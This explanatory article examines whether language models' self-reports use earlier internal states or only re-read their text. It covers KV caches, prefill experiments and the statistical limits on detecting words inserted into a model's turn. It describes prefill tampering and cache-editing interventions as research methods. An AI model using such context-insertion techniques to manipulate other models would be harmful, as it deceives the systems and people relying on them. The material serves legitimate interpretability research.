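# Reading one's own generated tokens versus accessing prior internal states in language models

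## How earlier text and earlier activations reach a model's next answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When a chatbot explains what it meant two sentences ago, it may be reading those sentences, as anyone else could, or it may be using something it computed while writing them, which never appeared in the text but which the software still holds in memory.

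Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this with a single word. Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, put "bread" into a reply by the company's model Claude Opus 4.1, in a place where it made no sense, and then had the model say whether it had meant it. The model disowned the word as an accident. Text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, is a prefill. (Engineers also use that word for the first pass over a prompt, which is a different thing.)

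The model could have answered that "bread" was probably a slip by re-reading the transcript and finding that the word did not fit, as anyone with the transcript could. But just before "bread" appeared, the model had computed a prediction of what should come next, and "bread" was presumably nowhere near the top of it. If that prediction is still stored when the question arrives, the model could retrieve it, which is recall. It could also work out again, from the earlier text, what it would have said there, which is recomputation. Lindsey could make the model claim the word as its own by changing activations from before the word, which re-reading alone does not explain.

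### One token, step by step

When a model processes the token "bread", it looks up the token's embedding, a long list of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a vector that each layer reads and adds to. The numbers a model computes along the way are called activations. The main model that Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues studied in *Latent Introspection* (2026) has 32 billion parameters and 64 layers, so its residual stream gets 64 rounds of additions per token.

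Each layer does two jobs. The first is attention, the only step that moves information from one token to another. From the stream at each position the layer computes three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream:

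$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vector. Roughly, the key determines which later tokens will pick something up from this position, and the value is what they pick up. Real models run many such "heads" side by side in every layer. The layer's second job falls to a feed-forward network, which works on the current position alone and adds its own result to the stream.

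After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, a step called sampling. The output at the position of "bread" predicts the token that follows it. The prediction for "bread" itself is made one position earlier, so that is where to look for evidence of whether "bread" was intended.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values at "bread" stay the same however the text continues. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested this by changing one entry in a long prompt, and the keys and values before that entry changed by exactly 0.0. The software therefore stores keys and values in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. Ronacher (2025), a software developer, describes the cache as a "working state" that the model derives from the conversation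 and keeps on the graphics processor, alongside the plain list of tokens.

### Which earlier states a later token can consult

The cache holds keys and values for every earlier token at every layer, but each layer reads only its own. When a later token reaches layer 20, attention there reads the keys and values that layer 20 computed at the earlier tokens, which reflect the work of layers 1 to 19 at those positions. The later token can use what layer 30 computed at an earlier token only from layer 31 onward. A conclusion that forms in a late layer therefore leaves few layers in which later tokens can use it.

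Unlike the outputs of earlier layers, the last layer's output is used only to predict the next token, because no further layer computes keys and values from it. It therefore affects later text only through the sampled token, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. The result of the random draw also reaches later positions only through that token, because nothing stored at the earlier position records which token was sampled.

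This loss is fairly small, because the keys and values of layer 64 come from the output of layer 63, where the prediction may already be nearly finished. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did find cases in which the last two or three layers sharply changed how strongly a model favoured "yes". Still, the computation at a later token can in principle use most of what went into an earlier prediction.

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, argued in a 2025 post, *How information flows through transformers*, that models can access their earlier internal states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite the post and summarise it in some of their prompts. It describes two channels for information. The residual stream runs upward through the layers at one position, and the keys and values run sideways from earlier positions to later ones. Information can move upward and sideways in many orders. For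 example, what layer 5 stored at one token can reach the attention step of layer 6 two tokens later by three routes. Layer 5 can carry it the whole way, layer 6 can carry it the whole way, or each can carry it one token. For $n$ layers up and $m$ tokens along, the number of routes is the binomial coefficient $C(m+n, n)$, which exceeds $10^{100}$ from the bottom to the top of a 64-layer model across a thousand tokens.

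The large number of routes shows that the architecture does not cut a model off from its earlier states, though the model may not have learned to send anything useful along them. Information that attention picks up in one layer can only go on to the layers above, so no chain of steps can be longer than the number of layers. Any longer calculation has to pass through written tokens.

### The belief that the state is lost

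In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post about their paper, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues call it a "common misconception" that language models keep no state from one token to the next.

There is a reasonable argument that a model can learn how it wrote something only by reading the text. Suppose a model writes a poem and then describes how it wrote it. In a textbook transformer, the model processes the whole text so far to produce each new token, then discards everything it computed except the token. The activations that produced the poem's second line are therefore gone by the time the model is asked about it. On this argument, only the poem connects those activations to the answer, so the model is in the same position as any other reader.

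Real software keeps the cache. If it discarded the cache, running the same weights over the same tokens would produce the same keys and values again, apart from rounding. As vgel and colleagues point out, it makes no difference to the model if the provider has recomputed the cache. The state behind line two is available to the answer whether the software keeps the cache or recomputes it.

The argument does hold in one situation, when a conversation exceeds the maximum length and the software drops the oldest tokens. The states are then recomputed from text that begins at a different point, so they may differ from the ones that produced the poem.

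If the text and weights determine a model's internal state, then anyone who has both can rebuild everything in the cache. Privileged access, meaning a way of learning about a model's internal states that an outsider with the same text lacks, therefore cannot depend on a secret record. It has to mean that the model's answer uses its own processing, which an outsider with only the text would have to guess at.

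### Conclusions that stay in the cache

In a setting unrelated to introspection, Li's study tests whether models rely on stored results when they could reread the words instead.

The prompt casts the model as a customer-support agent. An early line lists the customer's account role as verified administrator. A later rule requires the agent to carry out a verified administrator's requests as normal, but to refuse refunds to a suspended user and escalate the case. About thirty filler rules follow, then a refund request, and the model has to name its next action. Li built the cache for this prompt, then replaced the keys and values for the account role, two tokens out of roughly 958, with those for a suspended user and left all later entries unchanged.

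The edit had almost no effect on the decision. On a scale where 0 means the model acts on the old role and 1 means it acts as if it had read the new one from the start, the edit scored −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B. Also recomputing everything after the role raised the score to 1.0. Li's explanation is that the model works out what to do with this customer while it is still reading the prompt and stores that conclusion at later tokens, mostly punctuation and instruction words. It then uses the stored conclusion when it makes the decision. Li puts the contribution of the role's own entries at under 1%.

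To test whether the later tokens just hold copies of the role, Li kept the role fixed and changed one term in the rule so that the correct action reversed. Transplanting the later tokens' cache entries from one version of the prompt into the other transferred the reversed decision almost completely (0.998 to 1.009), while transplanting the changed term's entries had almost no effect. Because the role was the same in both versions, copies of it cannot explain this result. When Li planted the wrong conclusion in an otherwise consistent cache, the model followed it rather than the role still in the prompt.

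Li also argues that a few tokens account for most of the decision. On the Qwen and Llama models, the eight most influential positions recovered about three quarters of the decision, while eight random positions recovered almost none of it. On Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, eight random positions recovered about half, so the claim is weaker for those models.

The "under 1%" figure also needs qualifying. On Mistral-7B, the role-style edit scored 0.137. When the task was to look up a value nearly word for word, the original entries accounted for between 0.25 and 0.63 of the answer. The figure was 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama when the edited entry was inside a block of memory that Li had computed separately and spliced in.

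When Qwen3-8B wrote out a chain of reasoning before deciding, overwriting the entry alone was enough (1.00, against 0.00 when the same model answered directly), because the model reread the entry while reasoning. In one recorded run, it used 926 reasoning tokens to reach a decision, against 249 with a clean cache. The same model can therefore use a stored conclusion or reread the source, and writing out its reasoning first makes a large difference to which it does.

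A model's self-report can therefore depend on something the model concluded many tokens ago and never wrote down. Recall would need this kind of stored conclusion. But the conclusions in Li's study concern a customer's account, and nobody asked the models to report having reached one. The study therefore didn't test whether the models knew they had a stored conclusion, which is harder than using one.

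### Transcripts that change hands, and reasoning that disappears

All of this assumes that one model reads one unbroken context. In practice that often fails.

Suppose an application takes a conversation written with one model and sends it to a second model, and the user asks the second model what it meant earlier. The second model processes the transcript and builds its own cache. This cache holds activations from its own reading of the text, including its predictions of what would come next, and none from the first model. The second model therefore can't recall what the first model intended, though it may still answer well if the text makes the intention clear or if the two models would have said similar things.

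Software normally passes text between models, but not the cache. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel set up an exception in which a fine-tuned variant of a model produced part of the cache and the original model then read it. This is possible because the variant shares the original's architecture. With unrelated models, the stored numbers would have the wrong shape or represent something else.

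The other case is the reasoning that many models write before their visible reply, which some services leave out of the context afterwards. SyFI, a University of Washington project that analyses traces of AI tools, reports that Claude models, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, carry their earlier reasoning into the next step, while GPT-5.4 and earlier Codex models do not. Users often cannot see what goes back into the context. Zechner (2025), a developer, describes providers that return hidden material as an unreadable block of data, which the user's program sends back with the next request, but could not say whether the provider can still reconstruct the reasoning from that block after a long delay.

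If the reasoning has been removed, the model can no longer re-read it. The model also computed the keys and values of its visible reply with the reasoning in context, and as Li notes, changing a single token invalidates the keys and values of every token after it. The service therefore has to process the reply again without the reasoning, which gives different states from the ones that produced the reply. In this case, the belief that the earlier states are lost is close to true. A model that explains such a reply may be giving a sensible reconstruction of reasoning it can't access through either the text or stored activations.

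Discarding the cache but keeping the reasoning does no such harm, because the model ends up with the same states when it processes the same tokens again. SyFI distinguishes services that keep the cache they built while generating from those that send the output back as text for the model to reprocess. The choice affects cost and waiting time.

### Concept injection and internality

Text and weights normally determine the cache, so an ordinary conversation doesn't separate the two routes. Concept injection separates them by adding a vector that represents a concept to the model's residual stream at a chosen layer, which changes what the model computes without changing the transcript. To get a vector for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those on a control prompt. In the "bread" case, Lindsey added the vector at positions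 before the prefilled word.

Lindsey also sets conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state has to be accurate, and it has to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The description should also draw on an internal representation of the state, rather than come straight from the state itself. Lindsey does not directly demonstrate that models meet this last condition.

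Internality is the most important condition for telling the routes apart. It requires that the state influence the description without going through the model's sampled output. A description that could be inferred from what the model has already written does not count. A model fails this condition if it concludes from its own strange replies that someone has jailbroken it. It also fails if researchers steer it into an obsession and it identifies the obsession after writing a few sentences about nothing else.

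This strict standard excludes a lot of useful self-description. A model that writes out its reasoning and later summarises it correctly does not meet the standard. Neither does the first half of the "bread" experiment, since any reader could see that the word was out of place. But failing the standard does not show that the model was only reading the text. It may well have used its earlier prediction when it disowned "bread", and the transcript would look the same either way.

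## What inserted text can reveal in principle

Suppose the software that runs a model samples "bread" in one run, and a researcher types "bread" into the reply at the same point in another. From there on, the model computes the same activations in both runs. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the hidden state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, and the input does not include where those tokens came from.

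The random draw happens outside the network. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) models it as a sampler that adds an independent random number to the network's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. The network never receives the random numbers or any flag showing that a draw took place.

The two runs match only up to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that this order can depend on whether the software processed the text all at once or token by token. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation with and without the KV cache on three open models. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but in 16-bit arithmetic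 every pair of runs produced different text. In 32-bit arithmetic, both methods chose the same tokens.

An inserted passage, which the software usually processes all at once, could therefore carry slight numerical traces of having been inserted. It seems unlikely that a model could use them. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own internals, such as which "expert" a given layer had ranked highest for a given token. (Experts are small sub-networks, and models of this kind send each token through only a few of them.) When two experts' scores were so close that rounding decided which ranked higher, the trained model could name one of the pair but could only guess which one was correct.

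### The signal that animals have

Biologists think that animals get around this problem with an extra signal. When the brain issues a motor command, it also sends its sensory regions a signal derived from that command, with information about what the movement should feel or sound like. This signal is traditionally called an efference copy, but Whitford and Ford (2026) explain in *A primer on corollary discharges* that many researchers prefer the broader term "corollary discharge", because the signal can start at several levels of the motor system and need not be a literal copy. When a cricket chirps, a single neuron carrying this signal suppresses the auditory neurons.

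In the human version of the experiment, people say "ah" repeatedly, then listen to the recording some minutes later. Their auditory cortex responds less while they are talking than during playback. The response to their own speech is stronger when the experimenters distort the sound as they speak. In the models that Whitford and Ford describe, the brain compares the sound it hears with the sound it predicted, and tags the speech as self-generated if the two match. Researchers still debate the exact circuit.

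A language model has no equivalent of the difference between speaking and hearing a recording of one's own speech, since the same tokens produce the same activations whether the model generated them or someone inserted them. Its closest equivalent to the efference copy in human speech is the prediction it stored just before the word. The analogy is reasonable because the human signal also seems to come from the plan to speak, not from the command to the muscles. *Pars Opercularis Underlies Efferent Predictions and Successful Auditory Feedback Processing in Speech* reports recordings of a correlate of this signal in the 300 milliseconds before speech. But a plan to say "ah" settles what the person will say, while a model's prediction is a list of probabilities from which the sampler chooses after the network has finished. The prediction can therefore stand in for an efference copy only to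 the extent that it favours one word. If the model gave "toast" and "rolls" a probability of 0.3 each, the stored prediction fits both equally well.

### Models that treat their own choices as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, worked out what can go wrong without such a signal. Their first example is an imagined fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu is tacos, and the chatbot agrees, but the next time the customer asks, it says cheeseburgers again. The chatbot's own guess is still in the context, where it counts as information about the menu.

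The worked example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. In the records an opened box always contains the prize, so the model learns, correctly, that the expert opening box 1 means the prize is in box 1. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks either box with probability ½. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize, as it would if the expert had picked that box, although the correct probability is still ½.

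Let $\theta$ be the box that holds the prize and $a$ the box that someone opens. The two cases need different calculations:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The notation $do(a)$ comes from the study of causation and means that whoever chose $a$ did so without regard to $\theta$. Only an informed choice is itself evidence about $\theta$, and the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ represents that evidence.

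Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. They compared two methods, running each three times for twenty rounds. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs when it counted its own past choices as evidence, but settled on the best machine in all three when it treated them as interventions.

A language model's generated tokens are its actions, and the user's tokens are its observations. Ortega and colleagues argue that a token $x$ and its self-generated version $do(x)$ are best seen as different symbols, which a model would have to learn separately. Three binary tokens would then have 64 possible histories instead of 8. Chat transcripts already contain a crude version of this distinction, because special markers show whose turn it is. A prefill makes the marker wrong, because someone else chose the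 words in the model's turn, perhaps for reasons the model should take into account.

Their case rests on an invented dialogue and toy problems, with no measurements on a real language model. They also expect the effect to be small when the rest of the context already settles the hidden fact. Still, their argument suggests why a model that acts would have an incentive to recognise its own output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) argue that the first stage of training offers no such incentive, because the model only predicts a fixed body of text and its outputs have no consequences for it. The incentive can appear in later training, when the model generates its own replies. Researchers call text on-policy if the model generated it in the present context, and off-policy otherwise.

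### The probability that someone inserted a word

Since nothing records the draw, the only internal clue is how well a token fits the prediction that came just before it. Bayes' rule gives the weight this clue deserves. Let $p(x)$ be the probability with which the model would have produced token $x$ at that point, $q(x)$ the probability that an inserter would put $x$ there, and $\pi$ the probability of an insertion before anyone looks at the token. Then

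$$P(\text{inserted} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

For example, the prior odds might be even, so $\pi = ½$, and the inserter might pick at random from a thousand common words, so $q = 0.001$. If the model gave a word from that list a probability of 0.0001, the probability that it was inserted is 0.001/0.0011, or about 0.91. If the model gave it 0.2, the probability is 0.001/0.201, or about 0.005.

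The probability of insertion depends heavily on the prior. If people tamper with only one reply in a thousand, the same word with model probability 0.0001 has about a 0.01 chance of having been inserted, and the model should assume that it sampled an unlikely word. But being asked "did you mean to say that?" is a reason to raise the prior.

How well a model can detect inserted text also depends on how the inserter chooses it. Suppose a user asks for a number between 1 and 10,000 and the model picks evenly, so that every number has a probability of 0.0001. If an inserter also picks evenly, then $q = p$, and the model can't use the number to work out who chose it, even though the number was improbable. A token's surprise is the negative log of its probability, and entropy measures how spread out the prediction was. G. and Lindsey note that on a model's own text the expected surprise of the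 next token equals the entropy, so they measure surprise relative to entropy. This is a sensible substitute for comparing $p$ with $q$ when the model has no idea who might be inserting text or why.

For a longer passage, the ratios multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{inserted} \mid x_{1:n})}{P(\text{own} \mid x_{1:n})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Inserted text can also be detectable because it is too predictable. If an inserter always supplies the model's most likely token at ten points where that token had a probability of one half, no single token looks odd. But the model would have produced that run only once in 1,024 tries, while the inserter produces it every time. If insertion and generation were equally likely beforehand, the probability of insertion is now above 0.999. A model that checked only for surprising tokens would miss this.

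### The best any detector can do

Suppose a detector flags a token whenever it belongs to some set $A$. It catches a fraction $q(A)$ of the insertions and wrongly flags a fraction $p(A)$ of the model's own tokens. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and on genuine tokens, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[q(A) + 1 - p(A)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + q(A) - p(A)\big]$$

This is highest when $A$ contains exactly the tokens that the inserter is more likely to choose than the model. The gap $q(A) - p(A)$ is then equal to the total variation distance between the two distributions:

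$$TV(p,q) = \max_A |p(A) - q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The two error rates of any test must add up to at least $1 - TV$, so the best possible balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + TV)$. This is an old result, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), which is about detecting AI-generated content, gives the bound on error rates as Le Cam's lemma.

Most recent discussion is about telling AI text from human text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues derived an upper limit on a detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random AI text above a random human one (0.5 is guessing). If the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text is below 0.2, even the best detector's AUROC is below 0.7. They concluded that detection would get harder as models wrote more like people. *On the Possibilities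 of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, because the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows.

An inserted paragraph is much easier to detect than an inserted word, even if every sentence in it sounds natural, because each word choice adds evidence. Suppose the model writes "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40%, and the inserter has the opposite preference. The total variation distance between them is 0.2, so the best detector can tell which of them chose the word 60% of the time. With ten independent choices like this it is right about 73% of the time, and with a hundred, about 98%.

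Inserted text cannot be detected when $p$ and $q$ are the same. Suppose a developer has a model write a reply, wipes the conversation, and pastes the reply back in after the same prompt. The distance between $p$ and $q$ is zero at every token, so no detector can do better than chance, however long the reply is. This includes the model itself, even with perfect access to its earlier activations. If the developer pastes the reply after a different prompt, $p$ changes and detection becomes possible again.

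The formula gives an upper bound, and a real model may fall well short of it. The model has to access $p$, estimate $q$, and base its answer on the comparison. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 for the best model in one test with replaced replies.

### Temperature zero

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so $p$ is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Any other token in the model's turn must then be an insertion, even if it is a natural second choice. If the inserter picks the top token 10% of the time, the best balanced accuracy is 0.95. A weaker version of this rule applies when the software samples only from, say, the 50 most likely tokens, because a token outside those 50 could not have come from the model.

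To use this rule, the model would have to be told the temperature. The sampler applies that setting after the network produces its scores, so the activations do not contain it.

Rounding also makes the rule less exact. Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A strict detector that recomputed the top token could wrongly flag one of those eight answers as not written by the model. When the company fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In practice, a detector could allow for near-ties with little loss of accuracy.

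### Where the model could get its earlier prediction

To apply any of this, a model asked about "bread" needs an estimate of $p$. Re-reading lets it estimate $p$ from general knowledge of what a sensible reply looks like. This is enough for "bread", but useless for a choice between "big" and "large" unless the reader knows the model's habits. Recomputation and recall both give the model's own $p$.

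Geiping asked models about, among other things, the probability they had given to the token that came next and the entropy of an earlier prediction. Training worked for most types of question, including entropy, so models can learn to report at least some of what a detector would need. Geiping took the correct answers from the current model at each training step, and argues that with outdated answers the model could improve only by guessing from the context. But even with up-to-date answers, a model that recomputes its earlier prediction is rewarded as much as one that recalls it, and Geiping's definition deliberately doesn't specify the pathway.

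Lindsey describes recomputation and recall as two strategies but concedes that there is a spectrum between them, because a model can attend to anything from the raw input to a late-layer representation of what it was about to say. Suppose that, at the token before "bread", layer 10 represents the subject of the conversation, layer 35 a handful of candidate words, and layer 60 something close to the final ranking. If the model, at a later token, retrieves the candidates from layer 35 but computes the ranking again, it has recalled part of the prediction and recomputed the rest.

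The model may also have done the comparison much earlier. Lindsey notes that it could compute a token's likelihood from scratch at that token's position. If it stored the result, a later answer could retrieve the judgement that the word didn't fit without going back to the prediction. That answer would use an earlier internal state, but the state would be a judgement about the text, not a record of what the model had predicted.

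### Why the stored states have to change

In an ordinary run, the cache is a function of the transcript, $C = f_w(x)$, where $w$ is the weights. The model's answer $g(x, C)$ is therefore $g(x, f_w(x))$, which depends only on $x$. So for any model that answers by recall, there could be another that gives the same answers to the same transcripts by recomputation. Asking more or cleverer questions doesn't help tell the two apart, because each new transcript also determines its cache.

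A researcher also cannot look for two different transcripts that produce the same hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that under certain conditions different texts always produce different hidden states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* confirms that GPT-2 meets those conditions. Rounding makes the states vary slightly while the words stay the same, but Geiping's models could not report such tiny differences.

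Behaviour can still make some explanations more or less likely. If a model judges its own text better than any outside reader can, re-reading alone is a doubtful explanation. A model that has to answer in one word has only a limited number of layers in which to redo an earlier prediction, which somewhat favours recall. But this is an argument from plausibility, since nobody knows in enough detail how much a model can recompute in those layers.

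A direct test has to change the stored states without changing the words, as Lindsey did by adding a vector at the tokens before "bread". If the answer changes, it must have depended on those states, because the text is the same. But changing the prompt's early-layer states also changes the information available for recomputation, so a different answer could reflect either recall or recomputation. To isolate recall, the edit has to reach the late-layer states that carry the finished prediction, and the model must still be able to read the earlier text correctly.

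A negative result would be harder to interpret, because an experimenter who edits the wrong positions could fail to detect recall in a model that is using it. Li's edit to the account role similarly missed the conclusion stored at later tokens.

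## Self-reports that an outside reader can match

Changing a model's activations requires access to its internals. It is much easier to give the same text to another reader, such as a second model, and see whether it answers just as well. If it does, the first model could have given its answer from the text alone.

### A model guesses its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, wanted a self-report that a model could not simply copy from what people write about themselves, so they chose sampling temperature, which has no direct human equivalent. When asked to estimate its temperature, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having one. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are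 the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH".

Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Here the temperature affects the sentence's style, and the model infers its answer from that style. They reject a second case, in which a Gemini model wrote a poem and then claimed to have read it aloud several times. The model could not read aloud, and was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

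Comșa and Shanahan call their definition of introspection lightweight because it doesn't require access that others lack. Some accounts of human introspection hold that people work out their own mental states in much the same way as they work out other people's, and Comșa and Shanahan favor this view for models. Their definition therefore allows the causal path from an internal state to the self-report to run through the transcript, which Lindsey's internality condition rules out.

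### The thermometer objection

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think the lightweight definition of introspection is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person correctly says that they have a fever, the definition counts this as introspection, though anyone else could have read the thermometer.

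Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which introspection must give information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Introspection can still make mistakes under this definition. A model that guesses its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote does not qualify, because an outsider can read the same sentence and make the same guess.

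Taken literally, the definition may exclude too much, since an outsider with the weights could ask a copy of the model the same question using the same amount of computation. The definition is easier to apply if the outsider has to be a different model, which is how Song and colleagues tested it.

The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the original Gemini models were no longer available. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four nearly always reported a "HIGH" temperature after a crazy sentence and a "LOW" one after a factual sentence, whatever the real temperature was. Three of them also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

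In a second study, the models judged sentences from the two ends of the range, at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They were no more accurate on sentences they had just written than on another model's, but they did no better than chance on either.

By Song and colleagues' definition, then, these models did not introspect. They probably do not meet the lightweight definition either, since it requires accuracy, and correct answers at chance level are mostly luck. Comșa and Shanahan did not set out to measure accuracy, and they chose Gemini Pro 1.0 because its output varied more with temperature than Gemini Pro 1.5's. Their causal chain may have worked in that model but not in the newer ones.

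A self-report can also be causally linked to an internal state and still be of little use. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering models along emotional directions changed their numeric ratings of their own state in the expected way. But the ratings were not specific to the state being rated, and *Don't Ask* advises against using them as measurements unless they track the state as it was before the question was asked.

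### What access to earlier predictions would add

The activations don't contain the temperature, but a model that could recall its earlier predictions would still have an advantage over an outside reader. Temperature $T$ changes the probability of drawing token $x$ to

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model gave its top-ranked word a probability of 0.6 and two others 0.2 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the software draws the top-ranked word 82% of the time, and at 1.5 only 51% of the time. Over ten such words, a model that answered "LOW" whenever at least seven were top-ranked would be correct about 86% of the time. An outside reader would have to guess which words were top-ranked.

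The chance-level scores are therefore some evidence that the models were not using their earlier predictions in this way, but the evidence is weak because they were prompted to judge from the sentence. Each model also wrote its reflection and its final "HIGH" or "LOW" at the temperature under test, so at high settings the answer was partly random. This put it at a disadvantage to the models that judged finished sentences, which ran at temperature zero.

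### Labels made from a model's own activations

Other studies test whether models can report their own activations. In human neurofeedback, people learn to change their brain activity by watching a live score computed from it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this method for Llama and Qwen models. They showed a model a series of sentences about moral and immoral acts, each with a label of 0 or 1. They computed the labels by averaging the model's activations over each sentence, measuring how far the average lay along a chosen direction, and dividing the results into two groups. The model then had to label a new sentence.

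Accuracy improved with more examples and was highest for the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. Accuracy was lower for principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, especially those that accounted for little of the variation. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their own activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that although the labels came from activations, the model may have been able to work them out from the sentences. If a label mostly separates kind acts from cruel ones, a model can learn it from the examples as an ordinary classification task.

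They tested this in two ways. First, they shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction. The new direction was still a real feature of the activations, so a model with access to them could in principle report it. But it no longer corresponded to anything in the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell nearly to the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

The model may have had too few examples to learn an arbitrary direction. It saw at most 499, fewer than the number of entries in its activation vector, so even someone reading the activations directly could not have been sure which direction was meant. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with enough examples, using a Qwen model with a very long context window, and accuracy was again low. This makes a shortage of examples a less likely explanation, though the model still had to learn the direction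 from examples alone.

For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings alone, averaged over each sentence. This average discards word order, and no layer of the model has processed the embeddings. With similar numbers of examples, the classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions.

### The belief-conflict task

Singh and colleagues applied the same check to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a prompt might contain the statement that George Auriol worked in London, followed by a question about where he worked. The correct answer is Paris, so the model's knowledge conflicts with the prompt.

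Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each answer featured in the model's hidden states while it reasoned. They copied each hidden state into a separate run in which the model had to describe something, and checked whether the answer's name came up. "Belief dominance" is how often the name came up across layers and positions. They sorted the scores into low, medium and high, then showed the model 30 examples and had it predict the category for new questions.

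Singh and colleagues' classifiers received only the input embeddings of two names, either the subject of the question and the false answer, or the true answer and the false one. These embeddings did not show that the prompt contained a false claim. Random guessing among three categories would score 0.33.

| Who predicts the category | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
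|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Some of these gaps are within the margin of error. On a test set with equal numbers of each category, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.47 and the classifiers between 0.48 and 0.54. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up simple properties of the names, such as how common each name is.

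The classifiers trained on about 450 examples while the models saw 30, so an outsider might not learn the task as quickly as the model. The comparison still shows that two names contain enough information to reach the model's accuracy, which is all Singh and colleagues need for their argument.

### Neurofeedback with the words held fixed

Li and colleagues also asked models to control their activations, for example by writing a new sentence that imitated one of the two labels. A model can do that by writing about a kind act, without any special knowledge of its own activations. When the researchers prefilled the sentence instead, the activations still shifted. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the activations at the prefilled words may partly reflect what the model was planning to write instead.

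Under Aoki and colleagues' definition, a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if, first, an outsider who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it and, second, the model can access it because its internal states encode it. Unlike Song and colleagues' definition, this does not compare how much computation the model and the outsider use. Aoki and colleagues say an outside model can infer the answer in the temperature case, but Song and colleagues' outsiders performed at chance. On those results, temperature fails the second condition, since the models could not report it either.

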